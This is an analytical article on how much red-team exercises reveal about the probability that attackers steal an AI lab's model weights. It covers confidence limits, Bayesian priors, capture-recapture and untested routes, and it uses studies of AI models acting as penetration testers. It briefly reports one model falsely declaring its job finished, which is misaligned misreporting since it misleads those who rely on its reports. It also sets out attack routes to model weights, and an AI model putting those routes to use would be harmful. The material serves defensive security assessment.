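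A single success also leaves p very uncertain. After one success in one campaign, the usual 95% lower limit for p is 5%, because at any lower value a success would have had less than a 5% chance. The upper limit is 100%. Narrowing that range requires repeated campaigns. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about software that relies on AI. A successful penetration shows that an attack path is feasible, but if the system doesn't behave the same way every time, the tester should also report the number of trials and how often the attack worked.

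Repeating an exercise a hundred times is too expensive with human red teams but not with AI attackers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compares AI models that each attacked the same deliberately weak target many times. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, fully exploited the target in 56 of 100 runs. That puts p between about 46% and 66%, though only for that model and target.

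### Why closing one path may not lower p much

An organization that learns how the red team got in can close that path, but the effect on p depends on how many other paths remain. Suppose there are five paths in total, and a team has a 40% chance of finding and using each one, independently of the others. Then p is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Closing the path that the team used lowers p only to 87%. The organization would have to close four of the five to lower p to 40%.

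CISA's team in the SILENTSHIELD exercise used both an unpatched web server and a phishing email, so patching the server would have left the phishing route open. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different paths in its 100 runs. This suggests that an attacker who finds one route closed will often try another. It doesn't mean that the target had 98 separate weaknesses, because many of the runs fell short of full control and different paths may have relied on the same weakness.

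A repair lowers p much more if it removes a step that several paths share. If four of the five paths depend on the same stolen administrator password, one change to how the organization stores that password brings p from 92% to 40%. That is a good reason to ask testers for root causes as well as a list of vulnerabilities. A retest that only repeats the old attack can confirm that the old path is closed, but it can't show whether p fell to 87% or to 40%.

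## How much protection does it show when the defence holds?

Suppose Merrow's red team works for its full four weeks and the decoy file never leaves the network. The board can't conclude from this alone that p is low, because a team with a 50% chance of success fails half the time, and even a team with a 90% chance fails one time in ten. To judge how much the result supports, we can work out which values of p would have made it unlikely.

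The defence holds in all of n independent campaigns with probability (1 − p)^n. Like the lower limit after a single success, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that gives the observed result a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large this is close to 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is then roughly e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

| Campaigns, all with the defence holding | 95% upper limit on p | 3/n |
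|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 10% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

Merrow's single campaign rules out almost nothing. If a European bank runs four exercises in a decade and protects its target in all of them, the limit falls to 53%.

Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. A board that accepts less than 95% confidence may replace 0.05 with a larger number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests for small early trials. At 80% confidence, ten campaigns give a limit of 15%, but one campaign still gives a limit of 80%.

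Two successes in ten campaigns give an upper limit of 51%, so a lab that lost its decoy twice can have a lower limit than a lab that kept it in its only test. This can happen because the limit is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar oddity in drug regulation, where the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has observed.

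The table also shows how many campaigns it takes to expose a weakness. If p is 5%, 59 campaigns have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Statisticians call this chance the power of a test. *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* (Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) puts the power of a red team at 100%, because a team that gets in has confirmed that the route works. That is a good reason to trust a reported success, but when the defence held, the relevant figure is the chance that the team would have got in if the defence was weak. Against a lab with p = 50%, one campaign has a power of only 50%.

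The limit on the breach probability also depends on the number of real campaigns, k, and equals 1 − 0.05^(k/n). If k equals n, the limit is 95%, however large n is. To lower the limit to 10% for a year with three real campaigns, Merrow would need 86 tests in which the defence held.

### Predicting the next few campaigns

To calculate the chance that a coming attack succeeds, the board needs a prior, which is a statement of how probable each value of p seemed before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which all values from 0 to 1 are equally probable. After m campaigns in which the defence held, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of p proportional to (1 − p)^m. Averaging (1 − p)^n over that density gives (m + 1)/(m + n + 1) as the chance that the next n campaigns all fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

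n/(m + n + 1)

With three real campaigns ahead, the probability of at least one breach is 75% before any test, 60% after the defence holds in one test and 21% after it holds in ten. If the numbers of tests and future campaigns are equal and large, the probability is just under 50%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same for software that runs continuously. After any period without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for as long again without one.

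The uniform prior gives p a 50% chance of being above 0.5, so it is less neutral than it looks. Statisticians have several other priors meant to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares a family of them for ten trials in which the event never occurred. The 95% upper bound on p ranged from almost 0 to 24%, depending only on the prior.

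A prior can take the form of a set of imaginary earlier campaigns. The uniform prior is equivalent to having seen two campaigns, one of which succeeded. An optimist might start as if one campaign in ten had succeeded, and a pessimist as if nine in ten had. The table gives each person's probability that at least one of the next three campaigns succeeds.

| Prior | Before any test | After 1 | After 10 | After 100 |
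|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 25% | 23% | 14% | 3% |
| Uniform | 75% | 60% | 21% | 3% |
| Pessimist | 99.5% | 99% | 81% | 22% |

Merrow's one test barely moves either the optimist or the pessimist. The published record doesn't settle which of them is right.

Treating the upper limit as if it were p avoids the choice of prior but can give misleading results. Winkler and colleagues describe a blood test for rare disorders that had given about 13,000 correct negative results before a newborn tested positive. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, which might seem cautious, made the illness look less likely. It gave the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, whereas a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn that the limit can also be too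 low. Someone who is 99% sure that a failure probability is below one in 1,000 may act as if it were exactly one in 1,000, and ignore the 1% chance that it is higher, possibly as high as 1.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Winkler and colleagues want people to state their full prior candidly, but few people have good grounds for one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make predictions often and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters do, whereas a security expert hardly ever learns a lab's true p.

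Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the expert. Peter Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in 2011 in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The expert states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose a design review has given Merrow's board good grounds for being 50% sure that p is at most 0.05, and the board wants to know how sure it can be that p is below 0.2. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the worst prior for this kind of question. It puts half the probability at exactly 0.05 and the other half at 0.2. After m campaigns in which the defence held, the board's confidence is

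0.95^m / (0.95^m + 0.8^m)

This is 54% after one campaign and 85% after ten, and it passes 95% after 18. With a uniform prior, 13 would be enough.

The worst prior uses 0.2 rather than something like 0.99 because 0.2 is much harder to rule out. An attacker with p = 0.99 almost never fails, so a single campaign in which the defence held would nearly eliminate that possibility and leave the board 99% sure that p is 0.05. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a pessimistic prior can produce an optimistic conclusion in this way.

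The method works best when there is some chance that the system has no relevant faults. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that if engineers are 50% sure the safety software in a car model is fault-free, and the fleet runs for a year without a failure, the chance of a second failure-free year is above 80% even in the worst case. That belief is reasonable for some small, simple programs, but it would be hard to justify for an AI lab's whole network, its suppliers and its staff.

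This caution requires many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, took reliability targets that 4,602 failure-free tests would meet under a uniform prior. Their conservative method needed between about 39,000 and 52,000. A single successful attack can also make the calculation useless. If the board has said only that p has a 50% chance of being at most 0.05, a sceptic can assign that 50% to p = 0 and the rest to values close to 1. One successful attack rules out p = 0, leaving only the values close to 1. No number of later campaigns in which the defence held would then guarantee any confidence that p is low. To avoid this, the board would need evidence beforehand that p is probably low but not zero.

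### When ten campaigns count as two

These calculations mostly assume independent campaigns, but a team that attacks the same network ten times brings the same tools and habits each time. The usual formula for the effective number of campaigns is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. If ρ is 0.5, ten campaigns provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and the upper limit on p rises from 26% to about 81%. A hundred campaigns are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than two.

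The 81% is rough, because the formula describes the precision of an average, and how the campaigns are correlated also matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one circumstance, such as whether the team knows a certain technique, decides all ten campaigns alike, and that otherwise the campaigns are independent. The correlation is again 0.5, but the chance that the defence holds ten times is now 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5(1 − p)^10, which doesn't fall to 5% until p reaches 90%.

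Even 299 campaigns by AI attackers would give a 1% limit only for attacks by the model used. Using several human teams would help to the extent that they attack differently.

Doubts about independence can even make a long clean record worrying. Suppose the board starts with these beliefs:

- There is a 60% chance that p is 0.05 and campaigns are independent.
- There is a 35% chance that p is 0.5 and campaigns are independent.
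- There is a 5% chance that p is 0.5 but this team's campaigns all turn out the same way.

As the defence keeps holding, the board's confidence that p is 0.05 rises from 60% to 94% after seven campaigns. Then it falls, to 65% after 50 campaigns and 12% after 100. Even a lab with p = 0.05 has only a 0.6% chance of holding out 100 times in a row, so it becomes more likely that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for software, where the test cases may be unusually easy or the equipment may miss failures. (If there is a real chance that the software is perfect, they find that confidence levels off instead of falling.)

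One successful attack among the 50 would reassure Merrow's board. It would show that the campaigns don't all turn out the same way, and raise the board's confidence that p is 0.05 from 65% to almost 100%.

### Repairs and old results

After a red team breaks in, the organization usually repairs the weaknesses the team found and tests again. If the defence then holds, managers may want to treat the repaired network as new and ignore the earlier break-in. Littlewood and Wright examined a similar proposal for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies, and handling 4,603 of them without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. Under the proposal, software that failed would be repaired and then given the same test again.

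Littlewood and Wright object that any system will eventually pass if it can keep retaking the test. A lab with p = 0.8 has an 89% chance of passing within ten exercises. They recommend counting the earlier failures and assuming that the repairs made no difference, because nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the total risk. Suppose Merrow loses the decoy in its first test campaign, makes repairs, and keeps the decoy in the next three. With a uniform prior, the chance that at least one of three real campaigns succeeds is 43% if the board ignores the first test and 64% if the board counts it. Even 64% may be too low, because a repair can introduce a worse flaw than the one it fixed.

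Favourable results also go out of date as the organization installs new software and hires new people. Pooling ten years of tests gives a limit on something like the average p over the decade, which may differ a lot from today's p. One crude remedy is to give older results less weight. If each result loses half its weight by the time of the next test, an endless series of tests carries only as much weight as two fresh ones (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the upper limit on p never falls below 78%.

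### Can tests show more than the presence of flaws?

Many specialists doubt that security tests can support numbers like these. One reason is Matt Bishop's rule that testing can reveal flaws but never show their absence. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, observe that penetration testing produces lists of weaknesses and does not measure how secure a system is. Some engineers go further and reject all probabilities for design faults as an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that even a dispute over which methods give better assurance is about how often accidents will follow, so it is hard to settle without probabilities.

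A system can also have a low p despite having flaws. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Software can contain many such faults and still rarely fail. The reactor test could likewise have supported a limit of one failure in 1,000 without proof that the software had no faults.

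This reply is weaker for security than for reactors, because an attacker searches for an input that the software handles badly and a burst pipe doesn't. A flaw that would almost never matter by chance can therefore give an attacker a high p. Counting whole campaigns partly solves the problem, because the red team searches too, but the resulting limit applies only to attackers who search about as well as the team and have the same routes available.

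Lardieri and colleagues at the defence company Lockheed Martin suggest tracking how quickly a team finds new weaknesses and using the slowdown to estimate coverage, the share of weaknesses found so far. On one major defence programme, a team had found 80% of its eventual total by week 13 of 26, and 90% by week 16. They recommend stopping at about 90% coverage, which is more principled than the common practice of testing until time or money runs out.

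For estimating p, the last 10% of findings may matter more than the first 90%. On that programme, the last 10% was 134 findings, and an attacker may need only one. Lardieri and colleagues note that teams regularly discover critical risks late. The total also leaves out anything the team never found, and a slowdown in findings may have more to do with the testers than with the system. On a smaller programme, findings jumped in the third week, when the team could concentrate fully after a week of absences and distractions.

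Some of Lockheed Martin's tests finished as much as two weeks early, sometimes because nothing the team tried was working. If Merrow's team stopped after two weeks for that reason, the board should not count the result as a four-week campaign, because the team could have missed an attack that would have succeeded in week three.

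## How much does the result depend on who carries out the test?

If Merrow's red team fails to copy out the decoy, a different team might have succeeded. The direct way to check is to have several testers attack the same target. Few organizations pay for that, but researchers have tried it with AI models, human professionals and different methods of finding flaws.

### Four AI models against one weak server

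GPT-4o-mini's 56 successes in 100 runs come from a larger experiment in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*. In March 2026, Galip Erdem gave four AI models 100 attempts each at identical copies of a small server. The server had three planted weaknesses: a web shop that let attackers slip commands into its database, a login with a guessable password, and a file server that let anyone in. A run counted as full exploitation if the model exploited all three.

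| Model | Full exploitation, out of 100 runs | 95% interval for p | Runs that read the password file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 76–91% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–71% | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–66% | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 17–35% | 60 |

Claude's 61 is misleading because 39 of its runs ended early when Anthropic's servers were overloaded that night and the model stopped responding. Erdem first classified these interruptions as refusals by the model, but corrected this after checking the logs. Without the interrupted runs, Claude achieved full exploitation in 61 of 61 attempts, which puts the lower limit on its p at 95% and moves it from second place to first.

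The other models' failures also had little to do with the server's defences, which barely existed. Qwen failed in 75 of its 100 attacks. In 52 it reported the job finished too early, and in another 20 it stopped within three steps. GPT-4o-mini reached the 25-step limit in 23 runs. Gemini failed only 15 times, but in eight of those it stopped because a first scan suggested that the server was switched off. Someone who saw only Qwen's failure rate might wrongly think the server was fairly well protected.

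The ranking also depends on the objective. The file server held a file of passwords, but a model only had to list the file's name to get credit for that weakness. If the objective had been to read the file, Qwen would have come first and Gemini last. The set-up may partly explain this, because Qwen could see its whole history while the other models saw only the last five or so exchanges. Still, a lab that wants to know whether an attacker could copy a file should be wary of relying on a success rate for getting into the machine that holds it.

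Most earlier studies of AI attackers ran each model between one and ten times. With one run each, Gemini would beat GPT-4o-mini only 37% of the time, tie 54% of the time and lose 8% of the time. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model, enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about 18 percentage points.

All four models are now old, and the server was far weaker than anything that should be used to protect model weights, so the percentages are of little use to Merrow. But they show that a single run can give almost any impression of a target's security, even when the target is easy and never changes.

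### Ten professionals on one network

Human testers also vary a lot. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each worked for up to ten hours. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

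All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them administrator-level control of a system. If the objective had been to take over any one machine, all ten would have succeeded, and the result would have shown no difference between them. But the number of valid flaws each found ranged from 3 to 13. Together they made 69 valid reports of 49 different flaws, so a client who hired one of them at random would have learned of about seven of the 49 on average.

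Eight of the ten testers found an unprotected way to control a Windows machine remotely, and six got into the same server-management system. Most of the other flaws had only one or two finders. Matching the titles in the published list suggests that about 40 of the 49 flaws had just one.

Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents on the network, including their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models. The better of its two versions made 11 reports, nine of them valid, and came second overall on a score that combined severity and technical difficulty. Both versions got into an old management server that no human had managed to access. The humans failed because modern web browsers couldn't open its login page, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool. But ARTEMIS missed the Windows machine that eight people had found, which required using a graphical interface.

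The choice of method can matter even more than the choice of tester. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, tried four methods on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Tools that scan source code found 823 flaws, people exploring freely found 185, people following written test cases found 37, and tools that attack the running program found 23. Of the 1,033 different flaws, 1,003 turned up with only one method, and one turned up with all four. People exploring freely found more severe flaws than the code scanners did (165, against 142).

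### Estimating what every tester missed

The overlap between testers' findings can help estimate how many flaws none of them found. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of frogs in a pond. They catch and mark some frogs, release them, and later check how many frogs in a second catch are marked. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested using this method in security by commissioning three or more independent penetration tests of one target.

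Two tests are enough for a basic estimate. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12 flaws, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, its 10 are a third of 30. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m

The two teams have found 18 different flaws between them (12 + 10 − 4), so an estimated 12 remain. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. If both teams had found five of the same flaws instead of four, the estimated total would have been 24 rather than 30, and if they had found three it would have been 40.

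A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. The same results could come from a network with 65 flaws, 5 of them easy and 60 hard. (These are average numbers, so they needn't be whole.)

| | Total | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Hard flaws | 60 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| All flaws | 65 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

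Here 47 flaws remain, almost four times the estimate. Both teams find most of the easy flaws, which makes the second team look more thorough than it is. It finds a third of the flaws the first team found but only 15% of all the flaws on the network.

Geer passes on a remedy from two researchers who studied design reviews. They sort the flaws by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. In this example, that gives the correct counts of 5 easy flaws (4 × 4/3.2) and 60 hard ones (8 × 6/0.8). But the method only works if both teams find some of the same flaws in each group, and two real teams would often have no hard flaws in common.

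Repeated runs of AI tools show the same bias. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) includes ten identical AI audits of the code of Pillow, an image-processing library. An average run reported 134 suspected bugs, and a second run added about 32 new ones, so two runs shared about 102. From that overlap, capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 176, but the ten runs together reported 243. In *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), two versions of an AI tool found 10 and 9 of 13 planted flaws, with 8 in common. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 11, the number they had found between them, which would suggest that no flaws remained. Both versions had missed the same two flaws, which required attacks with several steps.

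The estimate itself does not reveal this. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI agent actions missing from several incomplete logs. When the simulated logs lost records independently, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true number. When records of the least visible actions were a fifth more likely to go missing, only 19% of them did, although the intervals were hardly any wider.

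Other problems push the estimate up. Two teams rarely report the same false finding, so false findings add to each team's count but not to the overlap. If three findings on each team's list were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 30 to about 16 (9 × 7/4). The estimate also rises when teams look for different kinds of flaws, because they then have fewer findings in common. In the OpenMRS experiment, the code scanners shared only one flaw with the other three methods, which had found 211 between them, so the formula would give a total of about 174,000.

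Someone also has to decide whether two findings are the same flaw. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing (feeding a program random inputs until it crashes), partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. In the example with two teams, treating two more pairs of findings as matches would cut the estimate from 30 to 20.

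If an organization fixes the first team's findings before the second team arrives, the two teams' findings won't overlap. For this case, Geer describes another method, which estimates the original number of flaws, N, from the drop in new findings. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the organization fixes them, and the second team finds 8 others. If both teams found the same share of the flaws present at the time, then 12/N = 8/(N − 12), so N is 36. This method also gives a wrong estimate if the first team finds the easy flaws and misses the hard ones.

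Even a correct count of the flaws wouldn't give p, because most of them don't lead to the weights. Capture-recapture is most useful as a warning. If two competent teams spend a month on the same network and share almost no findings, they have probably missed many others.

### Do cheap AI testers solve the small-sample problem?

A 16-hour run of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $291, so 59 runs would cost about $17,000. If the defence held in all of them, the upper limit on p would be 5%. A human team would need more than four years to complete 59 four-week exercises, and the network would have changed long before the team finished. Comparing the success rate of repeated AI runs before and after a repair could also show whether the repair had lowered p.

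But the 5% limit would apply only to that version of ARTEMIS. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, warns that one model tends to examine code the same way every time, which limits what it can find. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends merging the findings of repeated runs to see whether an agent keeps finding the same flaws or gradually finds new ones.

The number of findings that have turned up only once helps predict how many new ones another attempt would add. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses it to estimate the chance of discovering something new. In the ten audits of Pillow, 55 findings appeared in only one run, or 5.5 per run, so an eleventh run would add only five or six new findings out of the roughly 134 it would report. On the university network, about 40 flaws were found by only one person, so an eleventh professional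 would add about four new flaws out of seven reported. Auditing code and attacking a network are different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. The audits had found nearly everything that model could find, but the code may contain many more flaws.

The same limit applies to success rates. The 400 runs in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* have an overall success rate of 57%, which looks accurate to within about 5 percentage points. But as an estimate of how well such models do in general, that rate is accurate only to within about 39 points, because it comes from just four models whose rates differ widely. Running each model 10,000 times would barely help, because repeated runs of the same model, like correlated campaigns, add little independent information.

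An AI tester's results also depend on the tools used with the model. On the university network, GPT-5 found six valid flaws with ARTEMIS and four with each of two simpler tools. With two other tools it found none, because it refused the task in one and stalled in the other. dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on a deliberately vulnerable practice network. When dos Santos's own tool directed them, the models covered 96–100% of the attack techniques. The three Claude models also tested without it covered 21–54%, and dos Santos observes that unaided models tend to choose familiar attacks and ignore other open paths. The tool came with instructions for the kinds of attack that work on that network, so the gap might be smaller on an unfamiliar one. But a lab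 that tests itself with a bare model could greatly underestimate what the same model would achieve with better tools.

A model can keep missing flaws even when it has the necessary skill. Lin and colleagues picked four flaws that humans had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint, so its main difficulty was detecting them. More runs without hints might have kept missing the same flaws.

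AI testers have also tried only some of the routes into an organization. The agents in these experiments attacked over a network, and the university's rules forbade phishing and other attempts to deceive staff. Even many failed runs of this kind would provide no evidence about whether an attacker could get in by tricking or bribing an employee.

Merrow could use AI runs to measure p precisely for a few kinds of automated attack, and spend its budget for human testers on a variety of teams. Suppose half of all competent teams have an 80% chance of copying out the decoy and the other half have a 20% chance, so a team chosen at random has a 50% chance. If Merrow hires one team for three campaigns and it fails each time, the board can be 98% sure that it hired one of the weaker teams, but the next team chosen at random still has a 50% chance of succeeding. Three different teams chosen at random,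 running one campaign each, would all fail only one time in eight. If they did, the board would have some reason to think that Merrow was better protected than it had assumed.

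## What do the rules of a test leave untested?

If the rules of engagement forbid a route to every team, even a dozen different teams will leave it untested. A real thief could try everything that Merrow's rules exclude, including bribery and break-ins, so the red team's success rate measures only part of the risk.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose Merrow will face exactly one real campaign next year, by an attacker who tries every route to the weights. (With one campaign, the success probability and the breach probability are the same.) If the routes are independent and route i works with probability pᵢ, the attacker fails only if all k routes fail, so

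P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Suppose an attacker has seven routes into a company's systems. The rules allow the red team to try four of them, such as phishing and unpatched servers, and each has a 5% chance of working. The other three are a supplier, a bribed employee and a break-in at the data centre, and each has a 15% chance of working.

| Routes | Calculation | Chance that at least one works |
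|---|---|---|
| Four tested | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 19% |
| Three untested | 1 − 0.85³ | 39% |
| All seven | 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.85³ | 50% |

A red team that ran hundreds of campaigns would report a success rate close to 19%. That would be accurate for the four tested routes, but the probability of a breach by any route is 50%. Even if further tests and repairs made those four routes perfectly safe, the total would still be 39%. Halving the risk on each untested route lowers the total to 36%, compared with about 45% from halving it on each tested route.

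The 15% is invented, and the exercise gives no way to correct it, because the red team's results would look the same whether each untested route worked with probability 1% or 40%. The total would be 21% in the first case and 82% in the second.

Untested routes may be weaker than tested ones, because organizations mostly repair what testers have broken. In FY2023, DOT&E was extending its assessments to attacks carried by radio signals, which can reach the control systems of aircraft, ships and vehicles. It reported that relatively simple attacks of this kind had critically disrupted missions.

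The routes may not be independent. If they all share one weakness, so that any attacker who gets through a 5% route would also get through a 15% one, the total is only 15%. The total is also 15% if the attacker has time for just one route and picks one of the weakest. But in both cases, making the four tested routes perfect would not lower the total.

RAND considers that different kinds of attack can often serve as independent paths to an AI model's weights, and that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for gaps in another. CISA's 2026 advisory describes a similar problem at two organizations its red team attacked. Defenders at one of them isolated machines within minutes, as Paganini reports, yet the team took over both organizations' cloud environments. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) explains that the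 same weaknesses in cloud identities, the accounts that programs use to log in, let the team into both. Neither organization restricted when and how those accounts could log in, and CISA's red team has never seen an organization use that feature. If the rules had put the cloud out of scope, the difference between the two organizations would have looked much more important than it was.

### Which way each rule biases the result

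Most rules make an attack less likely to succeed in a test than in reality, but a few can make it more likely. The size of the bias depends on the attacker.

An organization can put a system out of scope because it is fragile or because somebody else owns it. Ownership has limited the Pentagon's testing of commercial clouds. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wanted the department to renegotiate its contracts with cloud providers. In FY2023 DOT&E wrote that limited access to the providers' own infrastructure had prevented independent assessments of whether commercial clouds could survive a cyberattack, although contracts and recent legislation by then required such tests. The situation has since improved somewhat. DOT&E's team completed two assessments of one provider's Zero Trust environment that year, and a list of DOT&E reports from 2024 includes one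 on Oracle's cloud. But we can't tell from the title whether Oracle let the testers attack the parts that customers never see, and DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* still calls testing in commercial clouds a challenge.

An organization can also leave a system out of a test because it has forgotten that the system exists. RAND warns that copies of the weights may survive as backups, as checkpoints left over from training, or as a researcher's temporary file. Uber, for example, lost user data from backups that it kept in a less secure environment. Merrow's exercise can't detect this problem, because the decoy is a single file made for the test and has no old copies to find.

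Suppliers and partners are usually off limits because a client can't authorize an attack on somebody else's computers, but real attackers use them. The thieves who took customer data from the retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to Target's network, according to RAND. CISA's SILENTSHIELD team got from one federal organization into another, but CISA has legal powers that a private testing firm lacks. For most clients, this rule makes the success rate too low.

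A ban on physical entry matters less if the attackers of interest are criminals on another continent, who would rarely send somebody to the building. It matters a lot if they are intelligence agencies, or employees who are already inside. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, so the equipment is easy to afford. Physical tests are also quite practical; DOT&E's programme carried out six physical security assessments in FY2023. RAND's list of measures for SL3 includes testing the security of the premises, so Merrow's exercise would not satisfy that list, even though it imitates an OC3 group.

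Bribery and coercion are harder to test. A tester could offer an employee a fake bribe, and RAND's SL4 list does include occasional tests of employees' integrity. A realistic test of extortion would require frightening somebody. The usual substitute is an assumed-breach test that starts with an employee's access. If the team then reaches the weights in 60% of campaigns, and a criminal group has a 25% chance of recruiting an employee, the route works with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%, but the exercise can't supply the 25%. If the team reached the weights in only 2% of campaigns, though, the route would be fairly safe however easy the employees were to bribe. (The 2% could still be too low, because a real employee knows which colleagues are careless and a team with a borrowed login doesn't.)

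In FY2023 DOT&E noted that military exercises do not generally permit the degraded conditions that a serious cyberattack might cause, and recommended that they include a wider range of disruptive effects. It designed wargames to rehearse the degraded conditions instead. A wargame can show how commanders would cope with an outage, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could cause one.

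An outage can help a thief copy a file. RAND describes attackers who deliberately break a critical service so that staff, hurrying to restore it, connect debugging equipment to a system that should stay isolated. Merrow's team can't try this, so its success rate underestimates a real attacker's.

The same caution can also make a success rate too high. LRQA's *managing risk in adversary simulations* explains that the testing firm might show it could compromise a payment system without carrying out the full attack. That is sensible with live payments, but counting it as a success means assuming that the remaining steps would have worked and that nobody would have noticed them. For model weights, those steps include moving a very large file out of the network, which is one of a lab's best chances to stop the theft. Merrow avoids this problem by requiring the team to copy out the whole decoy.

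Time limits almost always favour the defence. According to DOT&E, its long-running operations give red teams more time than one- or two-week exercises to do stealthier reconnaissance and find less obvious weaknesses. One such operation in FY2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams. An attacker who succeeds in 10% of four-week campaigns like Merrow's would succeed in 47% of 24-week ones. DOT&E considers a persistent adversary highly likely to get through any outer defence, given enough time.

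The duty to report critical flaws immediately also favours the defence, as it did at the infrastructure operator that CISA tested. Dropping the duty would be irresponsible, but the scorer can record how far the team had got before it reported the flaw and score the rest of the test separately. The repair slightly changes the network, and the later result may well be the better guide to the coming year.

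### Tests that are harder to withstand than a real attack

Unlike most rules, leg-ups and access granted at the start make it easier for testers to succeed. RAND's SL3 list also requires an elite outside team with access to the design and the code. An ordinary criminal group would have none of this help, so the success rate overstates the danger it poses. The rate may not overstate the danger from a more patient attacker. RAND advises labs at SL3 to assume that some attackers have unexpected access, or have spent more time studying a system than its developers did.

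Giving the red team inside information might offset the effect of forbidding some routes. In the example with seven routes, if that information raises the chance of success on each of the four tested routes from 5% to 15%, the red team succeeds in 48% of campaigns (1 − 0.85⁴), close to the true breach probability of 50%.

The agreement is a coincidence, and it disappears once Merrow acts on the result. If repairs halve the risk on each of the four tested routes, the red team's success rate falls to 27%, but the true breach probability falls only to about 45%. The board would think it had removed almost half the risk when it had removed about a tenth. Reporting what the team achieved with each kind of help, and listing the forbidden routes separately, is safer than relying on two errors of unknown size to cancel each other out.

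### RAND's 38 ways to steal model weights

RAND identified 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors, and grouped them into nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems. RAND did not sort them by how easily a red team could test them, so the sorting below is approximate.

| Category | An ordinary remote exercise may try | Needs extra permission or specialists | Needs other evidence |
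|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Publicly known flaws, with or without a full fix (2) | A newly discovered flaw (1) | A large stock of secret flaws (1) |
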